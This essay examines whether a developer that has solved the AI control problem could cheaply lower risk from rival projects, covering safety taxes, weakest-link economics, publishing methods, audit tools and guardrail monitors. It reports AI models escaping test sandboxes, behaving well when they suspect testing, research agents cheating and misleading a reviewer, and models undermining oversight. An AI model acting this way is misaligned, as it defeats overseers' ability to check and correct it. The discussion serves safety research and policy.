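# Whether a project that has solved the control problem can cheaply lower the risk from other AI projects

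## Why one safe project does not make the others safe

The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a very capable artificial intelligence does what its developers intend. A developer working on this problem focuses mostly on its own systems. However, several companies are building such systems at once, and an AI that escapes one company's control could harm people everywhere, including the customers and staff of more careful companies. If one developer, the safe project, solves the control problem for the AI it builds, it removes one source of danger but leaves the others in place. Whether it can also cheaply lower the danger from the other projects is a separate question.

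Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish local from global solutions in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. A local solution makes one AI safe, for instance by alignment (giving it the right aims) or by confinement, while a global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They think a local solution that stays local will not affect the course of history, because other AIs with other properties will appear. It becomes global only if something spreads it to other AIs, such as an international agreement, or if the first AI built on it becomes the only power in the world. One situation they hope to avoid is that one organisation understands safety well but another company creates the AI, which is close to the case considered here.

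The idea that developers might share safety work with one another comes from chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on that chapter, Bostrom feared that several projects close to building superintelligence would all sacrifice safety for a better chance of finishing first. He proposed collaboration as the remedy and expected five benefits from it: more safety in general, more sharing of safety ideas, slower progress, less damage from conflict over the race, and a fairer distribution of the gains. He therefore expected the sharing to happen as part of a wider collaboration, whereas a project that has solved the control problem would have to share its ideas with rivals who may not have agreed to collaborate. In a reply included in the notes, Miles Brundage thought the outlook was less clear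 than Bostrom did. He suggested that safety and capability might support each other and that customers might reward careful firms, in which case developers would invest in safety out of self-interest.

### What "solved" could mean

Writers use the term "control problem" in several ways. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines it as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Anyone who had solved that problem would have no reason to worry about other projects. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) separates the control problem, whether people can still correct a powerful AI, from the alignment problem, whether the AI behaves in ways that promote human flourishing, and considers what happens if humanity solves only one of them. Engineers also use "control" for the practice of restraining an AI they do not trust. The safe project has solved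 a different problem from these, that of making its own AI reliably do what the project intends. A project with bad intentions could solve it too. The solution therefore addresses accident risk, the chance of catastrophe from an AI acting as nobody intended, but not misuse risk, the chance of catastrophe from an AI doing what a harmful person or group wants.

How much the safe project can offer others depends on its solution, which may be only a method that works on one system. Developers find out by experiment what their training produces, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the results sometimes surprise the company. He adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. Even models from a single company can differ a good deal. Anthropic ran more than 1,800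 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement is large, but it was measured on Anthropic's own models, so it gives a rival little idea of what the same methods would do to a model of its own.

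A general recipe would help other projects much more, because another competent team could follow it on a model with a different design and different training data and get the same result. Any plan to share methods needs at least such a recipe. Without a theory of generalisation, the safe project might not know whether it had one or had been lucky with one model.

A proof that others can check would be better still. The nearest thing in current practice is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A rival or regulator who can check the argument doesn't have to take the developer's word for it, which matters a great deal between competitors. But a safety case covers one system in one context, so a rival who accepts it still has to make the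 case for its own AI. The practice is also young. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

No developer claims to have solved the problem in any of these senses. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, describes the sandboxes, monitoring and blocking safeguards that the company still uses with its models. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, and says that the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because it often suspects it is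 being tested.

Some researchers nevertheless think the field is close to solving alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replies in the same article that researchers are still working on "easy mode", since today's models are not really superhuman. The safe project is therefore still hypothetical, but worth considering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the article that he thinks safe AI is possible but that the world will not get it without regulation, which may matter more to the question of the other projects than this dispute does.

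### Cheap for whom

The word "cheaply" covers three separate costs, which fall on different people.

Helping other projects costs the safe project money, because its staff must fit its methods to systems they did not build. It may also lose some of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next project in capability. And it may leak know-how. If it lets others use its AI, they can train their own models on the outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic already defends its models against this. Sometimes the same measure serves both safety and secrecy. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid its models' written-out reasoning from users mainly to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation. At other times the two aims conflict. Pachocki observes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely intertwined with general AI progress. He gives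 the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which was key to the early AI assistants. A project that publishes such a method helps its rivals make their products better as well as safer.

Methods that are free to download can still be too burdensome to use, because the adopter (a project that takes up the safe project's methods) bears the safety tax, which is the extra money, time or lost performance needed to make its AI safe. Nobody knows how large this tax would be for a solved control problem, but present precautions give some idea. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing used to run a model). It also reports significant costs and delays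 to research from tighter security. A tax of this size need not ruin an adopter, but the adopter has little incentive to bear it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 experts, finds that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large.

Society bears the burden of enforcement and of any conflict that follows. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a United Nations agency to contain AI would need tighter and swifter powers than the International Atomic Energy Agency has, and would function as a world government for that one purpose. They also warn that a plan to use the first AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarise that AI. None of these problems arises if every project willingly adopts the safe method.

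Some plans look cheap only if we ignore one of the three costs. Publishing its solution costs the safe project little, but any project that adopts the solution still bears the safety tax. Using force against rivals would spare them the tax but might start a war.

### Five projects

A calculation with invented figures shows why adoption matters. Suppose five projects each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, so one project's failure does not change the likelihood of another's. The world avoids catastrophe only if all five projects avoid causing one, so their chances of avoiding it multiply.

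| Situation | Chance that no project fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five projects at 10% | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 41% |
| One safe, four at 10% | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 34% |
| One safe, four adopters at 2% | 0.98⁴ = 0.922 | 8% |
| One safe, three adopters at 2%, one hold-out at 10% | 0.98³ × 0.9 = 0.847 | 15% |

Making the one project safe lowers the total risk by about 7 percentage points. If the other four then adopt a method that cuts their risk to 2% each, the total falls by about another 27 points. If one of the four does not adopt the method, the remaining risk nearly doubles. Improving the method would not remove that project's 10% risk, even if it cut the risk from the three adopters to zero.

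The assumption that the projects' risks are independent is probably wrong. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that safety-relevant properties of AI systems can be correlated even when developers do not coordinate. In the extreme case, the projects share one weakness and, at equal levels of risk, either all fail or none do. The total risk then starts at 10%. It is still 10% after one project has made itself safe and three of the other four have adopted its method, because the hold-out is as exposed as before. It falls to 2% only when the last project adopts the method too. Correlation therefore makes the total risk smaller than it would be if the risks were independent, but the hold-out accounts for a larger share of it.

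The 10% risk assigned to the hold-out is also doubtful, because a project that refuses a cheap safety method is unlikely to be average. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions developers who tolerate more risk, or who care more about profit and power than about social costs. It adds, however, that more cautious developers may also have better access to resources and talent, which would keep the reckless ones behind. The calculation also assumes that each project's risk is fixed, whereas in race models such as the one in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), competitors cut safety to gain speed.

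The number of projects will not stay at five, either. Dewey (2015) points out in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if each project carries some risk, the chance of survival decays exponentially until the period of risk ends. He also allows that many projects may be unable or unwilling to take safety precautions. Even if twenty projects all adopt the solution and each carries only a 2% risk, the total risk is 33%. On these numbers, widespread adoption gives us more time, but something else has to end the danger.

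### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, which tempts each of them to free ride on the efforts of others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine whether the idea fits the challenges of advanced AI, with lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the possibilities in a 1983 paper. Varian explains them with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If a city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety is a best-shot good, determined by the best contributor. If it has one wall of uneven height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, its safety is a weakest-link good, determined by the worst contributor. In a third case, total effort, the contributions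 add up. Hirshleifer's own example of a weakest-link good, which Kovenock and Roberson recall, was a circular island whose inhabitants build dikes around its edge. The lowest dike determines how well the whole island can withstand a flood.

Varian works out how much effort each party will choose. Let party *i* gain a value *vᵢ* if the system holds, let each unit of its effort *xᵢ* cost *cᵢ*, and let *P* be the probability that the system holds, which rises with effort but ever more slowly. In a weakest-link system of two parties, party 1 chooses its effort to maximise

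*v₁P*(min(*x₁*, *x₂*)) − *c₁x₁*.

In a weakest-link system, a party that makes more effort than the other spends money for no benefit. Each party therefore matches the other's effort until a little more would cost it more than it gains. The party with the lowest ratio of value to cost stops first, and the others stop at the same level. In a best-shot system, only the party with the highest ratio makes any effort, and the rest free ride.

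Here *cᵢ* corresponds to the safety tax and *vᵢ* to what a developer believes it stands to lose in a catastrophe. In a weakest-link world, lowering the safety tax for the most reluctant developer or raising that developer's stake reduces the risk, but making the safe project safer does not. Varian also shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. The legal remedy he finds for these systems is a negligence rule, which sets a standard of due care and makes parties who fall below it pay the other party's losses.

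A party has less reason to free ride in a weakest-link system than in a best-shot system, because shirking lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. How far the result applies to AI developers depends on whether they see the same danger. A developer that puts the risk from its own system at 0.1% will stop working on safety early because it sincerely believes it has done enough.

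AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied the economist Scott Barrett's scheme for classifying goods to the case where governments lead the development of AI. It concluded that the control problem, taken in isolation, is a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids, which means that one capable country may find it worth solving alone. It classed the task of stopping any government from capturing the benefits of AI for itself as "mutual restraint", where states must refrain from something and agreements are hard to enforce. Barrett's scheme also suggests why applying a solution to the control problem is a different kind of task from finding one. He lists knowledge as a single-best-effort good, and one laboratory can find a vaccine. He lists the eradication of a disease as a weakest-link good, because the disease persists until every country has used the vaccine.

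By that analogy, the safe project has already made the best shot, and the remaining problem is weakest-link or close to it. In the five-project calculation, the adopters' efforts still reduce the total risk, and the worst project alone sets the total only under full correlation. The analogy fails if a safe AI can protect people against the unsafe ones, because then one good effort makes up for several bad ones and the problem is best-shot again. Pachocki wants aligned AI to secure infrastructure and guard against rogue agents, and he also wants widely mandated safety bars for everyone who continues development.

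Some people want the safe project to publish its methods, and they count on the safety tax being low enough that even reluctant developers will adopt them. Others doubt that rivals can or will do the safety work themselves, and would supply them with finished safety tools or with the safe AI itself, which could also defend the rest of the world. Those who expect some developers to refuse however low the tax is favour binding standards or, in the extreme case, a pivotal act, one decisive action by which the holder of a powerful AI prevents others from building dangerous ones. Sceptics fear that developers will respond to the added safety by moving faster. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems that could make alignment work counterproductive.

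## Publishing safety methods that are cheap to adopt

Companies have self-interested reasons to want control over their AI, whatever they think of the public good. An AI that escapes its developer's control can ruin the developer's business and, in the worst case, kill its staff along with everyone else. If the safe project publishes a method that demonstrably works and costs little to use, other companies should therefore adopt it without any treaty, law or threat.

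The cheaper a safety method is, the less companies need to agree about the danger before they all adopt it. Suppose a company values its own survival at $500 billion and believes that its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A method that cuts this chance to 2% is worth $40 billion to the company. A sceptical company of the same value thinks the method would cut its risk from 0.1% to 0.02%, so it values the method at $400 million. It will adopt the method at a cost of $100 million but not at $1 billion. These figures are invented and leave out all harm to people outside the company. Advocates of publication care so much about the safety tax because changing a rival's beliefs is hard, and lowering the cost of the method may be easier. A company that sees no risk at all will adopt the method only if it is free or also improves the company's product.

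### Karnofsky's case for cheap measures

In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky argued at length for cheap safety measures in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. He acknowledges that he is not neutral. He advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and his marriage to its president and cofounder gives him a large financial stake in its success. His argument also favours Anthropic's strategy.

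Karnofsky thinks many people are wrong to believe that every AI company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. Too many of the people involved do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them. He expects that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning. Companies like that will not give up speed for safety, but they might accept a measure that barely slows them down. Karnofsky wants Anthropic to develop such measures and then "export" them, either by persuading other companies or by creating pressure on them.

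Most of the cost then falls on the developer that goes first. Karnofsky compares this with solar power, where heavy early spending on research eventually led to a product that could compete on its own merits. He says that inside an AI company he can try an idea, discover a hundred ways it breaks or costs more than expected, and fix them all. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Such a defence takes a lot of work to get working, and more to make it cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily.

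Some alignment methods have already spread through the industry. Karnofsky names reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Critics object that these methods spread because they make AI more useful, so they are commercial innovations and not really about safety. Karnofsky leaves that dispute open. If companies adopted the methods to please customers, their spread is strong evidence that companies copy each other's product improvements, but much weaker evidence that they would copy a method whose only benefit is to prevent a rare catastrophe.

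A solution to the control problem would probably include both methods that attract customers and methods that don't. An AI that reliably does what its developer intends is a better product, so a large part of the solution might spread for commercial reasons. But an AI can behave well in ordinary use and still act dangerously once it has the power to get away with it. The part of the solution that prevents this attracts no extra customers, because customers cannot tell an AI that would act this way from one that wouldn't.

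### The race to the top

Karnofsky also describes a "race to the top", in which able researchers who worry about AI prefer to work for a company they regard as responsible. That company gets better staff, and its rivals have to become more responsible to compete for the same people. The rivals don't have to copy any particular measure, and they may come up with safety measures that the first company had not thought of. Recruits also help offset the safety tax. According to Karnofsky, many of Anthropic's best people are there precisely because they want to do safety work, and a company with better staff can spend some of their time on safety and still keep up.

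Recruitment can also work against a cautious company. In the same interview, Karnofsky says that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find it easier to hire people who want to be on the frontier and win. A reputation for responsibility is therefore most useful to a company that stays near the front, which takes much of the company's effort. A few years earlier, Karnofsky was not sure any company could manage both. He thinks Anthropic currently does, but he does not know whether it will still be a frontier company in a few years.

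His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubts that reputational pressure works on every company. He cites xAI, which carried on despite press coverage after an updated version of its model Grok started identifying as Hitler and making antisemitic remarks. Karnofsky replies that even xAI takes some precautions and has a frontier safety policy. He can imagine a world where the leading companies take better precautions than the companies behind them. He would not like that world, but he thinks it would be much safer than one where nobody had made the effort.

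A further weakness is that competition for recruits' approval will reward visible safety work first, and may reward nothing else. Anyone could see that Grok's remarks were a failure, but a recruit can't see whether a company's training has left its model with a hidden tendency to seek power, and the company itself may not know.

### The cage-free egg pledges

Karnofsky bases his model of outside pressure on animal welfare campaigns. When Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many campaigners were trying to turn individuals vegan or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who thought campaigners would do better to target corporations directly. Advocates then asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Karnofsky says that ten protesters would show up, the company would dislike the publicity, and it would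 make the pledge. Once some companies had agreed, others followed quickly. He considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme, although he puts adherence to the pledges at only about 50%, "maybe more".

He says that the approach works only because some measures are cheap for companies and still help the animals. A company weighs the cost of the measure against the damage from bad publicity. Ten protesters can persuade a grocer to change its egg supplier, but not to stop selling eggs. An AI developer makes the same comparison. Criticism might get it to add a filter that raises its running costs by a few per cent, but is very unlikely to get it to hold back a finished model for six months while its rivals release theirs.

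Karnofsky thinks the analogy is imperfect. AI companies are bigger than food companies and probably more willing to ignore protests. He also expects advocates for safer AI to spend more of their effort deciding what to ask for. Animal advocates had to settle on a cage-free standard before they could demand it, and people who want safer AI have to find measures that work and then make them practical. After that, AI companies may not resist much, since they already compete for staff by claiming to care about safety.

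A more important difference here is the effect of partial adoption. A company that keeps its egg pledge helps the hens that supply it, whatever other companies do, so if half the companies comply, they achieve roughly half the benefit. But an AI developer that breaks its pledge can still harm everyone. Suppose that one of the five projects in the earlier calculation is safe, two adopt the method and carry a 2% risk each, and two don't and carry a 10% risk each. The total risk is then 22%, compared with 34% if none of the four adopts the method and 8% if all four do. Adoption by two of the four therefore achieves a little under half of the possible reduction, and it would achieve none if all the projects shared one weakness.

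Wiblin similarly objects that the worst frontier AI may determine the outcome. Karnofsky answers that the side with most of the resources usually wins. For example, police follow many rules that criminals ignore, yet most countries have a fairly good rule of law. If the leading companies take precautions, he expects their AIs to help detect and stop the bad ones. He concedes that this could fail, for instance if the irresponsible companies are not behind the responsible ones, or if a small group could do enormous harm, possibly with biological weapons. His answer requires more than published methods because it relies on safe AIs actively defending the world.

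Cheap measures are meant to improve the situation, but he sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy playing an important role. The science of making AI safe is immature, and in his view high assurance would require an end to the race and rules that everyone has to follow.

These methods can also prepare the way for regulation, because a regulator can more easily demand a safeguard that one company already runs at low cost. Karnofsky helped to develop frontier safety policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and he describes them partly as prototypes for regulation. Such a policy requires a particular safeguard once an AI has a particular capability. For example, once an AI can help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company has to make it hard to jailbreak. Many readers took the policies as promises to stop development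 no matter what competitors did, but Karnofsky says he and METR never intended that.

### What a rival receives

A project can choose how much to publish about a safety method. Karnofsky suggests that developers could search their training for cases where they accidentally rewarded an AI for seeking power, cheating or lying, and remove those cases. Suppose the safe project has done this and it works.

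The project might publish only the finding that removing such cases makes its models less likely to deceive people. A rival then knows where to look and can avoid some dead ends, but it has to work out the rest itself. Findings also reach people who don't build AI. Karnofsky argues that a frontier company does good by informing the world about how its models behave, even if no competitor changes anything.

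A recipe adds the procedure: how to recognise the bad cases, at what stage of training to remove them, how many the developers can miss before the method fails, and what went wrong during the research. The recipe is most valuable to a rival if it includes the failures, because they account for much of the cost of the original research. A recipe also reveals something about how the safe project trains its models.

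If the project releases its code as well, the rival saves engineering time. How much it saves depends on how similar the two companies' systems are, since a program that searches one company's training records may not be able to read another's. But code reveals more than a recipe about how the project works, so the project has more reason to withhold it.

Training data could consist of thousands of labelled examples of cheating and honest behaviour. A rival can use them to train its own detector without paying people to collect and label new ones. But someone with bad intentions could use the same examples to train a model to cheat, and a rival may be able to learn from them what the safe project's models can do.

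The rival still needs a test suite to check whether the method has worked on its model. This is a set of situations that would expose a deceptive model. Publishing the whole suite would greatly help a careful developer, but a careless one could train its model on the tests until it passed, while the model remained unsafe. The safe project could guard against this by publishing some of the tests and giving the rest to an independent body, which would run them on each developer's models.

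A rival can learn from OpenAI's Model Spec how the company wants its models to behave in difficult situations, but not how to make a model behave that way. Karnofsky hopes most companies will publish such documents so that people can argue about what AIs should do.

### Sharing with some and not with others

Some of this material could help a careless developer build a more powerful AI, so the safe project might give its safety techniques to everyone, show only certain people what its most powerful systems can do, and give nobody the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Demonstrating a dangerous ability may convince a government to act, but it may also spur an incautious company to pursue the same ability. Anyone who obtains the weights has the AI itself and can remove its safeguards.

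Companies can share many safety practices with little risk. These include risk assessments, outside audits, background checks on staff, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and rules that stop any employee from altering or releasing a model alone. A rival that copies these practices becomes more careful without building a more capable AI.

Alignment techniques and evaluations of a model's abilities are riskier to share, but they could also improve safety the most. An alignment technique may make a model more useful as well as safer, and a rival may learn from an evaluation about a profitable ability it had not thought to look for. It is also hard to judge whether to share incident reports, because they can help other companies avoid a fault but can also reveal what an unreleased model is able to do. AI companies could share computer security advice the way cybersecurity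 professionals tend to, by publishing general guidance and keeping the details for smaller groups.

The safe project's solution is an alignment technique, so it is among the things that are both most useful and most risky to share. The project could publish all of it and reach every developer, including the reckless ones. Sharing it only through an industry body could keep some reckless developers out, but those are the developers whose risk the project most needs to reduce. Secrecy therefore makes most sense for the parts that add a lot of capability and little safety, if the project can separate them from the rest.

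The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to set up a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither company would keep the data from the tests. Such tests could reveal a fault in a rival's model, but they would not give the rival a way to fix it.

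### Why companies publish, and why they may still do too little

A company has less reason to keep its safety research secret than much of its other research, because customers react differently to unsafe models than to incapable ones. If a competitor's model cannot solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that its own model, Claude, can, and the customer switches. If the competitor's model blackmails the customer, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. One company's scandal therefore loses all of them business, and a global catastrophe would leave them no customers, so each company gains something when its competitors become safer.

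This reasoning does not apply to all safety work. Customers notice at once when one model refuses a harmless request that another fulfils, so a company that teaches its model to refuse only what it should has a better product and a reason to keep the technique to itself. We should therefore expect companies to share work on rare and terrible failures more freely than work on everyday refusals. This is encouraging, because the safe project's solution mainly concerns rare and terrible failures.

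An industry might share its safety research freely and still produce too little of it, especially if some companies free ride on the research of others. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $30 million and would save each of five companies $10 million in expected losses. Together they would gain $50 million, so the research is worth doing, but no company will do it alone, even though giving it away afterward would cost very little.

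*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research is particularly prone to this problem. Its costs are fixed and upfront, while its benefits easily spill over to others because ideas and algorithms are harder to keep private than machines. Many harms from AI also fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, so a company has little reason to count them.

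Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out a related case mathematically. One company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, after which the firms can pay for further safety training of their own. A firm's cost for each unit that it produces is

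*a* + *b*/*n*^*β*,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how costly the imperfections are, and *β* how quickly more data removes them. Only the firms pay for accidents. The provider gains from safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms and brings a higher fee, but the bargaining leaves part of that gain with the firms. As a result the provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry. The competing firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

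The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and its firms are the provider's customers, not its rivals. It still supports part of the argument from self-interest, because competition leads the firms that bear the cost of accidents to spend more on safety. It also suggests a difficulty for a project that gives its method away, since Tsoy's provider underinvests even though it collects a fee.

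The difficulty is somewhat smaller for the safe project because it has already paid for the solution. But somebody still has to make the solution cheap, adapt it to other kinds of model and revise it as models change. Karnofsky expects this work to be a large part of the job. The rivals who benefit from it have no obligation to pay for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the hazard that a racing company imposes on others from the contest for the prize. A free safety method lowers the cost of being careful, but the company still wants to arrive first and still does not pay for everyone else's losses.

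### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise much like the one the safe project would have to keep. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work, spread over the four years.

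The company said that it planned to share the results broadly, and that it saw helping to make other developers' models safe as an important part of its work. Solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved, a standard of proof that would also suit a sceptical rival.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly rejected its requests for more. One of them said nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI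 did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Other developers could read the paper, but they would have had to do the work on their own models. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. After Leike left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing the models then under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Such tests help OpenAI with its own products but probably give other developers less they can use.

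The team had to compete with OpenAI's products for chips, which shows how easily the work that comes before sharing a solution can lose out inside a company. A safe project that promised to adapt its method for rivals would face the same competition for resources, and the rivals would have no way to make it keep the promise. The episode does not tell us whether OpenAI would have shared a solution, because it had not found one.

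## Supplying safety tools and the safe AI itself

Even if the safe project publishes its method in full, rivals still have to adapt it to their own models. The project could save them much of that work by giving them finished products, such as a safety test or a trustworthy AI that checks their models. Rivals could use these without understanding the research behind them, just as a company can run a virus scanner without knowing how to write one.

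Products can also protect the safe project's secrets better than publications. A rival that uses an online monitoring service sees which actions the monitor blocks, but not how the safe project trained it.

### Test and audit software

The easiest product to hand over is software that tests for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that does this for any language model. The user describes a scenario, an "auditor" model simulates it over several turns of conversation, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Anthropic's first trial of Petri used 111 scenarios on 14 leading models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios.

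Governments release such software too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published Inspect, a toolkit for building and scoring tests, in May 2024. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the code, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, abandoned its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect because the toolkit had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has also built its testing platform on Inspect. In 2026 AISI published a guide to the infrastructure that supports the tests, such as safe places to run untrusted code. Most teams had been developing this infrastructure from scratch.

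So people will use a good free tool instead of building their own. But AISI, Apollo and METR test AI for a living, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a competing developer would test its own model and act on a bad result. A competitor might also suspect that another company's test favours that company's models. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the industry will see the results as neutral.

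The main obstacle is that a dangerous model can pass safety tests, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave well until the test is over. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it acknowledged that its testing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

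A less experienced rival should not treat a clean result from the same software as proof of safety. The safe project would presumably have better tests, because it could hardly know it had solved the control problem without them. But tests only find faults, and the rival would still have to repair them.

### A trusted AI as a guardrail

The safe project could also supply an AI that checks the rival's AI while it works. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would pursue no goals in the world and would only try to explain it and estimate probabilities. Developers could put such a system around a less trustworthy AI as a guardrail. Whenever the untrusted AI proposes an action *a* in a situation *s*, the guardrail estimates how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and blocks it if

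*P*(harm | *a*, *s*) > *t*,

where *t* is the highest risk the operator will accept. The guardrail has to predict what the action will do. It doesn't have to know how the rival trained its AI, so one guardrail could serve several developers.

Even a very accurate guardrail can block many harmless actions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's AI takes a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A guardrail that catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would block about 1,000 harmless actions a day, which someone would have to review or do without. A rival in a hurry would therefore have a strong motive to raise *t*.

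Developers already use ordinary language models for simpler versions of this job. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used them to monitor AI agents doing safety research. Before an agent could train anything, one monitor read its code and rejected any plan that broke the rules. After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their written-out reasoning, for cheating. It caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. One of the eight, planning to disguise a forbidden kind of training data, reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight got a method into the top three for its problem.

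These agents were fairly easy to catch, because they were not trying hard to hide and often wrote their intentions down. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models. The monitor and the agents were also the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and could have shared blind spots. A guardrail from another developer is less likely to have the same faults as the AI it checks, which gives a rival a reason to get one from the safe project. However, the guardrail has to predict the consequences of whatever the rival's AI proposes, which is harder if the rival's AI is more capable. If the safe project falls behind, its rivals' AIs could get past the guardrails it supplies.

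### Lending AI researchers

A rival may lack the people to fix what the tests find, so the safe project could lend it AI research labour. The study by Chen and colleagues is a small trial of this idea, in which Claude repaired models built by other organisations. The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters and came from the Qwen (Alibaba), Phi (Microsoft), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Olmo (Allen Institute) families. The researchers chose ten common failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, and for each one picked a model with plenty of room to improve.

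For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the result, and the agents read one another's findings on a shared forum. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on the outputs of Claude or any stronger AI. This last rule would suit a safe project worried about distillation.

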